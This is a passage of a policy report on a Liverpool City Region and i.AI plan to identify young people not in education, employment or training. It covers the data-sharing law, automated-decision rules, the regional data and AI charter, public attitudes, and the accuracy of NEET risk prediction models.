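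The power in section 77 can cover quite sensitive information. The original list of bodies included the police, probation services, youth offending teams and two kinds of health authority that have since been abolished, so the partners will need to check which health bodies the current version covers. During the debates on the bill, the schools minister Jim Knight told MPs that the information shared with Connexions, the youth advice service of the time, could include a teenager's health, family and social needs (TheyWorkForYou (2008)). He also said that the clause under discussion would not add to the data Connexions held. He was describing a system for caseworkers, so his remarks are weak support for scoring every pupil in a region.

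For people in their twenties, the partners would probably rely on the Digital Economy Act 2017. Section 35 lets a listed public body disclose information to another listed body for an approved objective, if that objective applies to both. Ministers set the objectives in regulations.

No current data-sharing objective is specific to young people who are NEET. *The Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2018* contain five objectives, covering multiple disadvantages, television retuning, fuel poverty, water poverty and early learning in Scotland. Separate regulations from 2024 cover identity checks. The closest fit is the multiple disadvantages objective, which lets public bodies identify and help people or households with at least two of 13 listed problems. One of these is "not being in education or training", which applies only to people aged 16 to 24. Others include unemployment,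 ill-health, disability, homelessness, being a care leaver and irregular school attendance.

An unemployed 19-year-old who is not studying therefore has two of the problems and qualifies, as long as they affect her adversely. So does a 21-year-old who is too depressed to work or study. But a healthy 21-year-old who has stopped looking for work and lives with his parents may have only one. The partners could argue that he counts as unemployed, since unemployment in the regulations "includes" people who are actively looking for work, and nothing there clearly excludes people who are not. They could also count a problem affecting someone else in the household, such as his mother's illness. Otherwise the power does not cover him, although the case for joining records is strongest for people like him.

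The objective also suits forecasts poorly, because a 15-year-old who often misses school has one listed problem, and being at risk of becoming NEET does not count as a second. The partners also cannot know how many problems a person has until they have joined the records. The regulations allow sharing that helps to identify people with multiple disadvantages. That supports some matching, but probably not copying everyone's file in case it proves useful.

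Schedule 4 of the 2017 Act, read with the regulations, shows who may use this objective. The list includes the education and work departments, HMRC, the police, councils, combined authorities, schools and colleges. It does not include any English NHS body. The Cabinet Office, the science department and the culture department are also not on it, though they can use other objectives. i.AI therefore cannot receive these records in its own right, whichever of those three departments now employs its engineers. It could still handle them as a service provider to the Combined Authority or a council, because the regulations cover those who provide services to a listed body for this objective.

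Scotland has already used this route. Its careers agency, Skills Development Scotland, joined the list to receive employment data from HMRC and identify which people aged 16 to 24 were NEET. This is a precedent for English regions, though they would have to follow the rule about two problems.

Ministers could write a better objective, but not quickly. A Public Service Delivery Review Board examines proposals and advises the minister, who must also consult. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to join the fuel poverty objective, it said in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) that it needed "a clear legal gateway". The government had begun consulting on wider changes to fuel poverty data sharing in July 2025, and the regulations were still in draft a year later. At that pace, an objective for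 NEET young people would arrive after the Liverpool partnership had ended.

These powers mostly allow bodies to share records but don't require them to, so a cautious college or department can refuse. In *Our data sharing fears hamper support of NEET young people* (2026), Venugopal Agrawal of Policy Connect blames much of the problem on fear and misunderstanding of data protection law. He is probably right about 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom the powers are clear. But some of the hesitation over health records and inactive adults comes from real gaps in the law.

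### What data protection law adds

Besides a power to share personal data, each partner needs a lawful basis for using it under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. For a council this will usually be "public task", which means the use is necessary for a job the law gives it. Consent would suit a guidance tool that a young person chooses to open, but it cannot work for a search meant to find people no adviser has met.

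The law also restricts using data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. An organisation must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the person and what safeguards exist. The purposes are closely related when a college tells the council that a student has left so that an adviser can ring her. They are much further apart if a surgery passes on a note about self-harm to help rank people for job advice, which the doctor's separate duty of confidentiality would normally forbid anyway.

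Data on health or ethnicity need an additional legal justification, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest that the law recognises. This requirement would still apply without NHS records, because an illness code in a school register and an autism diagnosis in a special needs plan are also health data.

Before they start, the partners must write a data protection impact assessment if the project is likely to put people at high risk. A plan to combine and score the records of thousands of teenagers almost certainly meets that test. In the assessment, they must describe what they will do with the data, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and explain how they will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, they must consult the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They should also use the assessment to deal with errors like Kayleigh's and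 to consider whether something less intrusive would work, such as getting colleges to report early leavers within a week.

### When an adviser has only a ranked list

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on decisions that software makes alone. The old law banned such decisions if they had serious effects, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has generally allowed them with safeguards since 5 February 2026. People must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, have a human intervene and contest it.

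Stricter rules still apply to automated decisions based even partly on health or other sensitive data. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) allows these only if the person has given explicit consent, or if a contract or a law provides the grounds and there is also a substantial public interest. A council that ranked people using illness absences would therefore have a strong reason to keep a human properly involved.

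The ICO page, a draft from 31 March 2026, also explains what "meaningful" human involvement requires. The human must review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to change it, consider the relevant data, and understand how the system works and where it goes wrong. They must do this for every person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Having a human design the software is not enough either. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer.

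Suppose an adviser receives 600 names in order of risk score, with no other information, and has time to call 200. She decides what to offer those 200, as ministers have promised professionals will, and those decisions easily pass the test. But the decision not to call the person ranked 450th was in effect automated, and she could not have corrected it because she could not see why his score was low.

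The restrictions apply only to "significant" decisions, those with a legal effect or a similarly serious one, so whether this breaks the rules depends on how much the call matters. If the person ranked 450th can walk into a youth hub and get the same help, missing a phone call may not be serious enough. If the list decides who gets a limited number of subsidised jobs, the ICO's examples suggest the decision is significant, since they include refusing access to a public service and affecting someone's education or employment. The ICO adds that a decision that hardly matters to most people can be significant for children and others at risk. Where an organisation cannot tell which people a decision will seriously affect, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

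The partners could avoid most of this problem by letting advisers see the facts behind each score, move people up or down and record why. Spending five minutes on each of the 600 files would take 50 hours, which is feasible once a term but not every week. Staff would also have to judge each case themselves, and those short of time may simply follow the score. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

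The ICO says that software which suggests videos is unlikely to have a significant effect on the user. A job recommender is similar if the user can also search for other vacancies. A tool that hid university courses from people with poor school results would be harder to defend.

### Equality and what the public should see

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their work affects people of different sexes, ethnic groups and religions, disabled people and others whom the Act protects. They must do this before they adopt a tool and while they use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty because the force had not properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the supplier's assurances were not enough. In Liverpool, the partners would need to test whether a score fails to identify, for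 example, young mothers or carers, whose school records may contain nothing to explain why they later stopped working.

The government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies explain what a tool does, what data it uses and how humans oversee it. Central departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly, but councils and combined authorities are only encouraged to. The partners have left open who will own the Liverpool tools, and the answer could determine whether a record is compulsory.

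If the partners use the 2017 Act, their data-sharing agreement should appear on the government's public register. The register's *Public Service Delivery* page lists multiple disadvantages as an active objective. With some exceptions, the partners must tell people how their data is used. The law does not generally require them to publish the impact assessment, the equality analysis or the memorandum of understanding, but anyone can request these under freedom of information law.

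It is unclear whether the partners had published any of these documents by early December 2026. Most were not yet due, as the Cabinet Office promised the agreements and privacy assessments only before the project uses personal data, and a transparency record cannot be written until there is a tool to describe. But both sides had agreed the memorandum by 20 November, and they could release it now. The main text of the announcement only summarises it. Publishing it before January would be most useful to residents, because the priorities are still under discussion until then.

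## What residents and young people say about the use of data and AI

The partners have promised to follow the Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI, as well as the law. The charter's 11 principles came from a Residents' Assembly, at which 59 local people spent four days in March 2025 learning about data and AI and discussing how organisations in the region should use them.

The Civic Data Cooperative, a research project at the University of Liverpool, ran the assembly. The university and the Combined Authority set up the Cooperative in 2020 to improve the use of data in local services, according to the University of Liverpool's *Civic Data Cooperative (CDC)*. The Combined Authority paid for the assembly and convened it with the university and the local NHS, according to the Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025).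 All three gave presentations on the first day and later signed the charter, so its first signatories had also helped to shape it.

### How the residents reached 11 principles

In January 2025 the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for assemblies by lottery, wrote to 21,000 households. It chose participants at random from those who replied, within quotas for gender, age, ethnicity, disability, qualifications, council area and knowledge of AI. *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, by the independent evaluators Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025), found that the group closely matched nearly all the quotas but leaned slightly towards the better educated. Only five people who had never heard of AI replied, and four of them declined to take part.

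The residents met on two Thursdays and two Fridays. On the first day they heard about AI projects already running in the region. The organisers meant the second day to balance this, but only half the tables spent time on possible harms. They added a talk on risks to the third day, by which time many residents had formed a favourable view. Few residents objected, and 50 of the 52 who answered a survey agreed that the information was fair and balanced. But people who are new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out. Of the 52, 35 said they would have rated their knowledge of AI as low or very low before the assembly, and none rated it that low afterwards. Yet when the evaluators later asked 31 of them to explain what AI was, only about seven gave a reasonable definition.

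The evaluators counted about 80 draft principles from the tables. *From the people, for the community* (Rempel, 2025), an account by one of the organisers, gives the number as 60. Over lunch on the last day, the chair grouped similar drafts and cut the list to 22. The residents ranked these anonymously, casting 55 votes, and the top 12 went forward. After comments from the organisations involved and a debrief with residents, 11 remained. Some residents did not understand how the chair had shortened the list, and the evaluators suspected that people had voted for their own table's wording. But only one of the 31 who answered the final survey was unhappy with the result. So the government's description of the charter as "written by residents" is fair, although the organisers did much of the editing.

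### What the principles would require of the tools

The principles in Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) cover community benefit, security, accountability, transparency, inclusivity, privacy, obeying the law, reporting results publicly, managing risks, balancing innovation against its drawbacks, and independent review. Most are too general to settle a design question, but the notes under each principle are more specific, and a few would impose real requirements on i.AI's engineers.

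Privacy would be the hardest principle to meet with a tool that finds young people. Under the note on this principle, people should always have a way to opt out of data sharing and AI. This goes further than the law, which gives people a right to object to many uses of their records but lets a public body override the objection in some cases. A young person can easily decline to use a job recommender if an adviser will give the same help without it, but she can opt out of a risk score only if she knows it exists. The partners would have to tell every young person whose records they planned to join, and those who have lost touch with services are the least likely to see the message.

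The opt-out could also backfire. If a college withholds the record of a student who has opted out, and she therefore appears in none of the joined records, she will look like one of the "hidden NEET" people the software is searching for, and an adviser could ring her. To avoid this, the partners would need to keep a list of people who had opted out and remove them from the results, which means holding some information about them and matching it correctly.

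Accountability is easier to achieve. Each project must name the people responsible for dealing with bias, correcting the software, monitoring it and training front-line staff, and must give users a contact for challenging a decision. The i.AI engineers are due to leave after 12 months, so at least some of those named would have to work for the Combined Authority or the councils. The contact would be little use to people who got no call because of a low score, unless they could see the score and the facts it was based on.

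The charter also requires a plain-English entry on a public register, which must disclose any use of AI and later report the outcomes. Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* (2025) calls this reporting mandatory. The Combined Authority has signed the charter, so this is a firmer commitment than the national transparency standard, which it is only encouraged to use. The guide includes a form on which project teams explain who will benefit, how they will know the benefit has happened and how they will evaluate it. The partners have not announced an evaluation plan, which they would need to complete this form properly.

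Under the inclusivity principle, the partners should involve the affected communities throughout the project. In this case, those are young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), including those too ill to look for work. The form includes a question about how much their involvement can change the plans.

Residents also wanted the region to lead in using data, and the note on balanced innovation warns against letting bureaucracy and data silos (records that organisations keep apart) hold back progress. The charter therefore does not oppose joining records, and the partners can fairly cite these points in support of the project, as long as they also offer the opt-out.

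The charter's principles leave out two protections that matter for this project. The first is a limit on reusing data for new purposes, which residents discussed but the final text does not explicitly include. The law already restricts such reuse. The second is a requirement that humans make the decisions. Before the assembly, some of its advisers worried that residents would demand this, and Beckett and Fryer-Smith credit the optimistic speakers on the first day with preventing that demand. The government's pledge that professionals will always decide on a young person's support therefore goes beyond the charter.

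Some evidence suggests that local people would welcome the pledge. A participant in a public discussion of health care said, "I don't want AI to have the final say," according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Liverpool AI summit on the day report*. The University of Liverpool's *First-of-its-kind AI Charter* reported that Charley Day, an assembly member from Bootle, hoped services would improve without completely losing the human touch.

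### Whether anyone can enforce it

The charter has no legal force, and no organisation owns it. The evaluators expected that nobody would police the signatories and that signing would amount to a pledge. Signatories are responsible for publishing the risks of their own projects, and the main penalty for not doing so is that a project "could potentially lose the stamp of the Charter".

The best check is an independent review, which must take place at least every two years and include residents. The signatories launched the charter on 3 July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027. If i.AI's 12 months run from January, that is about halfway through its work, when a review could still change the tools. It is less clear who will organise the review. The evaluators say the Cooperative's funding was due to end in December 2025, while the University of Liverpool says 2026. The university also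 says the charter will remain central to the work of the bodies that take over.

The University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter* lists the Combined Authority, the university and NHS Cheshire and Merseyside as the original signatories. i.AI and the six councils are not among them, though the councils hold many of the records that the project would need. The council leaders sit on the Combined Authority's cabinet, but that is weaker than a signature from each council's own data team. The partners could easily fix this by having i.AI and all six councils sign before January.

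Of the 31 residents who answered the final survey, 25 believed the principles would have an impact. One thought the charter could not be enforced because it had no tangible targets, and another feared that without training it would become a list of platitudes. The evaluators also saw early signs that some organisations might adopt only the parts they liked.

Little public evidence shows that the charter has changed a project so far. The signatories agreed to use it when they approve and set up large data and AI projects. Liam Robinson, the leader of Liverpool City Council, said at the launch that the region had already begun to use it. The Cooperative has described its Digital Commons, a shared data platform, as governed by the principles, according to HDR UK's *Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative*. Neither account mentions a project team doing anything differently because of the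 charter.

The pages on AI in Liverpool City Region Combined Authority's *Annual Review 2025-26* describe pilots in Knowsley, Halton and St Helens, supported by technologies such as AI, for groups that include 16 and 17-year-olds who are not in training. i.AI wants to help some of the same young people. The pages do not mention the charter. If the Combined Authority published a completed charter form for those pilots, residents could see what compliance means in practice before the new project starts.

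### How the assembly compares with public opinion

The evaluators used a question from a national government survey to ask residents what overall effect AI will have on society, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). They left out people who answered "don't know".

| Group | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, August 2023 | 14% | 58% | 25% |
| Residents before the assembly | 1 of 36 (3%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
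| Residents afterwards | 3 of 45 (7%) | 14 of 45 (31%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |

Before the assembly, the residents included about the same share of enthusiasts as the country as a whole, but a smaller share of sceptics. Only one person was in the lowest band, compared with about five in a group that matched the public. By the end, well over half the residents were in the top band. The evaluators could follow 28 people individually. Of these, 14 became more positive, three became more negative, five did not change and six had started with no opinion.

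Residents may have come to like AI partly because they understood it better, but the upbeat first day could have had the same effect, and at least one facilitator encouraged a table to be positive. Rempel acknowledged a positive bias both in the materials and in what residents said afterwards. Nobody ran a second assembly with a less upbeat first day, so there is no way to separate the effect of learning from the effect of the speakers.

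A large random survey can estimate how many people hold a view today, including people who would never spend four days discussing data. An assembly can show which conditions people attach to their support after they have had time to debate. In this case the conditions included an opt-out and a public register, which a tick-box survey might not have revealed. But 59 people are too few to estimate what share of the region would accept the project or rank the principles the same way.

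People who are optimistic about AI in general may also object to particular uses of it. For example, someone could give AI 9 out of 10 because of its use in cancer scans and still object to a council using it to score teenagers. The residents' discussions were more mixed than their scores. *The Community Charter on Data and AI* (Rempel, 2026), drawing on recordings of the last two days, identified both hope for change and fear of harm, as well as worries that power imbalances would stop communities from benefiting and that AI would damage human ingenuity. The evaluators also noted that the residents did not distinguish between software that finds patterns and software that generates text. Their views therefore can't show whether they would be happier with a risk score or a chatbot.

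The most relevant local evidence on joining records is NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Public and patient perspectives on non traditional health data uses*, which found that residents trust the NHS highly with their health data but that this trust "drops immediately outside of health contexts". Views on uses unrelated to health varied greatly, but people wanted organisations to intrude as little as possible. By that standard, they would probably accept a college reporting an early leaver but not the use of GP notes, even if the partners found a legal way to get them. A survey for this project should ask about each type of record separately, because a single question about "joined-up data" would hide this difference.

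LCR Be More's *AI for All* reported a warning at a regional AI summit that residents had less confidence in AI, trusted it less and used it less than people in the rest of the UK. If this is right, young people may be slow to take up even a good guidance tool, and national approval figures would overstate local support.

### Young people and their advisers

The region asked young people about AI at a Youth AI Summit in October 2025, which 200 students and other young people attended, according to the University of Liverpool's *University's leadership in AI showcased at regional summit*. Schoolchildren from five of the six boroughs worked on letters about their hopes and fears. Four young people then read the letters on stage to Tiffany St James, the region's chief AI officer, who was preparing its AI strategy (St James, *CAIO Weeknote #04*). But a school event cannot reach young people who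 are NEET, such as a 21-year-old who left education three years ago.

The assembly may have included very few NEET young people or none. The organisers set no quota for employment status, though the evaluators mention that some participants were between jobs. Young people who are NEET make up less than 2 per cent of UK residents aged 16 and over, so a perfectly representative group of 59 would include about one. Even a representative survey of 2,000 people would include only about 34, and the margin of error on their answers would be around 17 percentage points either way. The partners would have to recruit NEET young people deliberately to learn what they think.

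They should also avoid relying on a few confident volunteers. Young people at a discussion reported in Wilton Park's *Young people's trust and participation* said that organisers often invite the same individuals to meetings and consultations, which puts pressure on them and narrows the range of views. The easiest NEET young people to invite will be those already in a youth hub or on a training scheme. They can say whether a job recommender is useful, but someone who has avoided services for two years could better say how an unexpected call from the council would feel.

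Advisers' opinions also matter because they will have to act on what the software produces. An older University of Liverpool survey of teachers and young people in the region found a substantial gap in what teachers and advisers knew about AI. It was designed to plan school outreach, so it provides little evidence about whether advisers would trust a risk score. The university's *Civic Data Cooperative Project* describes workshops it held with council staff in summer 2025 on what stops them from using AI well, including some where staff built Lego models of their data problems. i.AI could start with those findings, then ask advisers about specific designs, such as whether they would want to see a score before or after meeting a young person.

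Advisers could also help to reach people who would not attend events. The assembly paid residents for their time and travel, and similar payments would help NEET young people to attend an event like it. But a person with severe anxiety may not want to spend a day in a room of strangers even if paid, and might talk more freely to an adviser they already know, or answer a few questions by text message.

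## Tests of whether records can predict who will leave education and work

An adviser who receives a risk score needs to know how often such scores are right. Researchers can measure this without contacting any young people, because old records contain both the warning signs and what happened later.

### How analysts build and test a score

Analysts first choose an outcome to predict, such as spending a year NEET before the age of 25. They then build a score by fitting a model to the records of an earlier year group whose later history they know. To test the score, they fit the model to only some of these pupils, then apply it to the rest and compare its forecasts with what happened.

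Analysts leave some pupils' records out when building a model because it can fit the records it is built on too closely. If two of the three pupils who changed school one March later became NEET, a flexible model may treat a March move as a warning sign, although it was a coincidence. Testing the model on the pupils left out exposes such mistakes. It does not show whether the model will still work ten years later, after changes to exams or the job market, so analysts should also test it on a later year group. If they compare hundreds of models, the one that does best on the test pupils will have done so partly by luck, so they will need another group of pupils to test it fairly.

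Precision is the share of flagged people who become NEET. Recall is the share of people who become NEET whom the model flagged beforehand. In an invented example, 800 of 10,000 pupils will become NEET. A model flags 1,000 pupils, including 320 of the 800, so its precision is 32 per cent and its recall is 40 per cent. It flags 680 pupils wrongly and misses 480. Picking 1,000 pupils at random would find only about 80 of the 800, so the model does four times as well as chance.

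The same invented model gives different results if the service flags more or fewer pupils:

| Pupils flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 690 | 55% | 14% |
| 500 | 210 | 290 | 590 | 42% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 320 | 680 | 480 | 32% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 480 | 1,520 | 320 | 24% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 640 | 3,360 | 160 | 16% | 80% |

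A service that doubles its list from 1,000 to 2,000 pupils reaches another 160 who will become NEET, but also talks to another 840 who won't. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to pupils who are flagged, because a friendly phone call does little harm to a pupil who didn't need it, while a label that follows the pupil to college might do more harm.

The share of pupils the model classifies correctly is a poor guide to its usefulness. In the example, the model classifies 88 per cent correctly when it flags 1,000 pupils, but a model that helped no one because it flagged nobody would classify 92 per cent correctly.

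Researchers also report the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pupil who became NEET than to a random pupil who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure does not depend on a cut-off score, so it is useful for comparing models, but a service can't use it to work out how many of its calls will go to the wrong people.

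### The checklists councils use now

Many English councils use Risk of NEET Indicators (RONI), which are simpler than a statistical model. Staff or software count how many characteristics on a list, such as poor attendance or a spell in care, apply to each pupil. The Department for Education's *Identify and support young people at risk of being NEET* (2025) advises councils on choosing the indicators and describes a version built into their national tracking system. Schools can also use OnTrack+, which the Careers & Enterprise Company developed, according to Youth Futures Foundation's *Identifying and supporting young people at risk of becoming NEET* (2026).

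Blackpool's checklist has 15 indicators, and a pupil with seven or more counts as high risk. *NEET Risk Index* (Addario, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that school staff often filled it in from memory and that some schools did not take part, so the council had scores for only 70 to 90 per cent of pupils. The council also could not check whether seven was a sensible cut-off, because it did not know what most of the pupils did after 16.

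Blackpool's checklist and the national version both give every indicator the same weight, which can mislead. In Addario and colleagues' own model, having been in care and having had free school meals for at least three years together multiply a pupil's odds of becoming NEET by about 6.4, other things being equal. Persistent absence in Year 10, suspension in Year 11 and falling below the expected standard in maths at primary school together only double the odds. A checklist that counted all five equally would rank a pupil with the last three above a pupil with the first two.

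The UK government's *Risk factors for becoming NEET* found that a person's risk rises steadily with the number of risk factors they have. A count should therefore separate pupils with many risk factors from those with few, but be worse at ranking pupils with similar totals. Addario and colleagues did not test Blackpool's checklist on the pupils they used for their model, so they can't say how much weighting the factors improves accuracy.

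Some councils have adjusted their checklists to local conditions. Youth Futures Foundation's *Research into the use and effectiveness of Risk of NEET Indicators (RONIs)* (2026) describes seven of them. One reduced the weight of free school meals because so many local pupils were eligible. A special school found that the usual indicators would flag all its pupils, so they couldn't help it choose 20 or 30 to refer for support. Another council uses machine learning to update the weights as each new year group leaves school. The councils thought their tools worked well, but none had carried out a formal impact evaluation.

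A council that trains a model on its own tracking data also has to deal with missing outcomes. FFT Education Datalab's *Using administrative data to study initial post-16 destinations* (2026) found that about 20 per cent of young people were "not known" or absent from this data, including most former private school pupils, while only about 1 per cent appeared as NEET. If analysts treat the missing people as not NEET, their model will partly predict which young people the council manages to trace.

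### What a million English pupils show

Addario and colleagues, at the National Centre for Social Research, avoided much of this problem by using national records. They followed 1.09 million state school pupils in England who were in Year 6, the last year of primary school, in 2005/06 or 2006/07. They linked school records to later records of study, pay and benefits. About 12 per cent of the pupils spent at least 12 consecutive months NEET between the ages of 16 and 24. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each school year from Year 6 to Year 11, with an adjustment for each council area.

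The researchers give the example of a Year 11 pupil in Blackpool who has been in care, had free school meals for several years, was often absent at 10 and 11, and got weak results at primary school and at GCSE. The weights for these facts add up to 2.99. Adding the model's starting value of −3.40 gives −0.41, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of about 40 per cent. They prefer to report a score from 0 to 100, which is 44 for this pupil, because a percentage might suggest more certainty than the data can support.

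When they flagged everyone with a probability above 50 per cent, precision was 64 per cent and recall was 25 per cent. The model classified 89 per cent of pupils correctly, barely better than the 88 per cent it would have got by flagging nobody. Addario and colleagues advise against using such a strict cut-off, since a pupil with a 30 per cent risk is already well above average. They published the number of pupils and the NEET rate in each band of scores, from which one can work out the results at other cut-offs:

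| Lowest score flagged | Share of pupils flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 71% | 13% |
| 50 | 5% | 60% | 28% |
| 40 | 11% | 46% | 48% |
| 30 | 24% | 31% | 70% |
| 20 | 45% | 20% | 86% |

The recall figures are approximate. The bands contain about 119,000 people who became NEET, whereas the main results have 134,147. Recall at a cut-off of 30 would be about 62 per cent if measured against the larger number.

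The study also provides local figures that the national labour force survey can't. Among about 32,500 pupils from the six Liverpool City Region councils, 16.5 per cent had a year-long NEET spell, ranging from 13.8 per cent in Sefton to 19 per cent in Liverpool. That is about 2,700 people in each year group of 16,000. If a cut-off of 30 flagged the same proportion of pupils in the region as it does nationally, it would flag about 3,800 a year. The actual number would probably be higher because the region's NEET rate is above average.

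A single regional model could miss differences between the councils. In St Helens, pupils' odds of becoming NEET were about 40 per cent higher than their records would suggest. Knowsley's NEET rate was slightly higher, but its pupils' records accounted for nearly all of the difference from the national average. The model can't show what raised the risk in St Helens. Possible causes include the local job market and poor transport.

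### Why a new tool might do worse

Addario and colleagues tested their model on the same pupils they had used to build it. With a million pupils and a few dozen facts about each, chance patterns probably had little effect on the results. Changes over time are a bigger concern. These pupils finished Year 11 in 2011 and 2012, before the pandemic, and schools have since replaced the primary school levels that the model uses. The researchers recommend testing it on a later year group.

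The Year 11 model is the most accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.83, but it uses GCSE results, which pupils get in late August, days before most colleges start. An adviser who wanted to help during the school year would have to use the Year 10 model, which scores just over 0.80, or an earlier, less accurate one.

Precision also depends on how common the outcome is, and a year-long NEET spell at any time over eight years is much more common than being NEET at 16 or 17. If an equally good model had to predict an outcome that affects 4 per cent of pupils, its precision at the cut-off that flagged 24 per cent of pupils in the study would fall from 31 per cent to about 14 per cent, because there would be far fewer pupils to find and slightly more false alarms.

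Some of the outcomes may also be wrong. The researchers counted people as NEET in any month when they appeared in no record of study or work, which could include people who had moved abroad or whose records did not link properly.

The researchers had to drop mental health, home education, young parenthood and involvement in crime because the data on them were too patchy. *Predictors of becoming not in education, employment or training* (Gladwell et al., 2022) estimated that a young person's aspirations, their engagement with school and the local youth unemployment rate each affect the risk as much as cognitive skills do. School databases don't record aspirations, though an adviser can learn about them in a ten-minute conversation.

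Adding sex and ethnicity did not improve the English model. This is a good reason to leave them out of the score, but the partners would still need them for their equality checks.

Better records don't fully solve the problem. *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* (Kuikka, 2026) used Finland's population registers to predict long-term employment and unemployment. Models that repeatedly split people into smaller groups did better than logistic regression, but they still made wrong predictions for most of the unemployed. Their overall accuracy came mainly from correct predictions for people who had jobs. Outcomes in general were harder to predict for people whose parents had little education, although predictions of unemployment were slightly better for them.

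### Two earlier disappointments

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, had already run a discouraging test with four English councils, building models to predict eight outcomes for children known to social workers. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), each model predicted whether a case would get worse after a point where a social worker had to decide whether to intervene. The work took 18 months, and Knowledge Hub's *What Works for Children's Social Care (WWCSC) report* (2020) dates the results to September 2020.

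None of the models reached the researchers' threshold of 65 per cent accuracy, Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, later said at an event covered in the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*. He added that the models showed no systematic bias beyond any already in the data. According to *Bad decisions*, published by the campaign site Rights for Children, the best model missed four out of five children at risk. It also claims the model wrongly flagged three out of five children who did not need help. Taken literally, this would mean the model flagged most of the children. It more likely means that three out of five flags were wrong, a precision of 40 per cent.

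In Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, Sanders said that anyone who says prediction works should now publish how well their models perform. It is reasonable to ask this of i.AI. But the study tried to distinguish between children who were already in difficulty, which is harder than finding high-risk pupils in a whole year group, where most pupils have few problems. It therefore does not show that NEET prediction must fail.

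The Fragile Families Challenge, also published in 2020, tested a much wider range of methods. Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave hundreds of researchers survey data on American children from birth to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. No entry was very accurate, and the best did only modestly better than a simple model that used four facts chosen by an expert.

Six outcomes may be too few to support a general conclusion, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, trying up to 15,160 models for each. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, and for almost a third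 of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Choosing from thousands of models typically raised R² by 0.01 compared with a prediction based on a single fact about each child.

The English NEET data look more promising, with an R² of about 0.22 by a rough calculation from Addario and colleagues' score bands. Their study covered a million pupils, against 2,121 families in the American study, and could use GCSE results from the year pupils left school. Their outcome also covers eight years, so one piece of bad luck matters less. Cantrell and colleagues likewise found that measures combining several answers were easier to predict than single answers.

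Cantrell and colleagues did not test some newer kinds of AI, such as models pre-trained on many other tables of data, and these might do better. Their results still suggest that i.AI's engineers should first build a score from a handful of facts, and adopt a more complicated model only if it clearly beats that score. Advisers would also find the simple score easier to understand and correct.

### Better predictions or more advisers

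Even a good model may not be the best use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares two ways a service can find more of the people in greatest need, by improving its predictions or by seeing more people.

They assume that people's outcomes and the model's errors both follow bell curves. Let α be the share of people the service can see, and β the share it wants to find. Recall is then

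Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

where ρ is the square root of R². Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of people fall. Φ₂ is the probability that two quantities with correlation ρ both fall below their respective points, in this case that a person is among both the worst-off and those the model ranks lowest.

In one example, a service wants to find the worst-off 20 per cent of people, can see 20 per cent of people and has a model with an R² of 0.25. The formula gives a recall of about 44 per cent. Improving the model's R² to 0.45 would raise recall to about 54 per cent. Keeping the old model but seeing 40 per cent of people would raise recall to about 69 per cent, a gain more than twice as large.

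When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the service can see no more people than it wants to find, a small increase in capacity always helps at least as much as an equal increase in R². The English NEET model, with an R² of about 0.22, falls within this range. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Better prediction matters most when a service has almost no idea whom to look for, or when its model is already nearly perfect.

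Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also take cost into account. In the example, doubling the number of advisers is the better choice only if it costs less than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model. They leave recurring costs to future research. Advisers must be paid every year, while engineers can improve a model once and share it with every council, so including these costs could favour prediction if several regions used the same tool. But raising R² from 0.25 to 0.45 may be impossible at any price, whereas a council can hire another adviser if it has the money.

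The argument also holds only if wrong flags do no harm and finding people is the hard part. The second condition is doubtful in England. The council with the machine-learning checklist recently lost a service that helped young people apply for college, because its funding ran out. Local staff told the Youth Futures Foundation's researchers that identifying young people had little value if nobody could then support them. If the Liverpool partners have to choose, they should protect the services that advisers refer people to before paying for a more accurate score.

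### Finding people no service knows about

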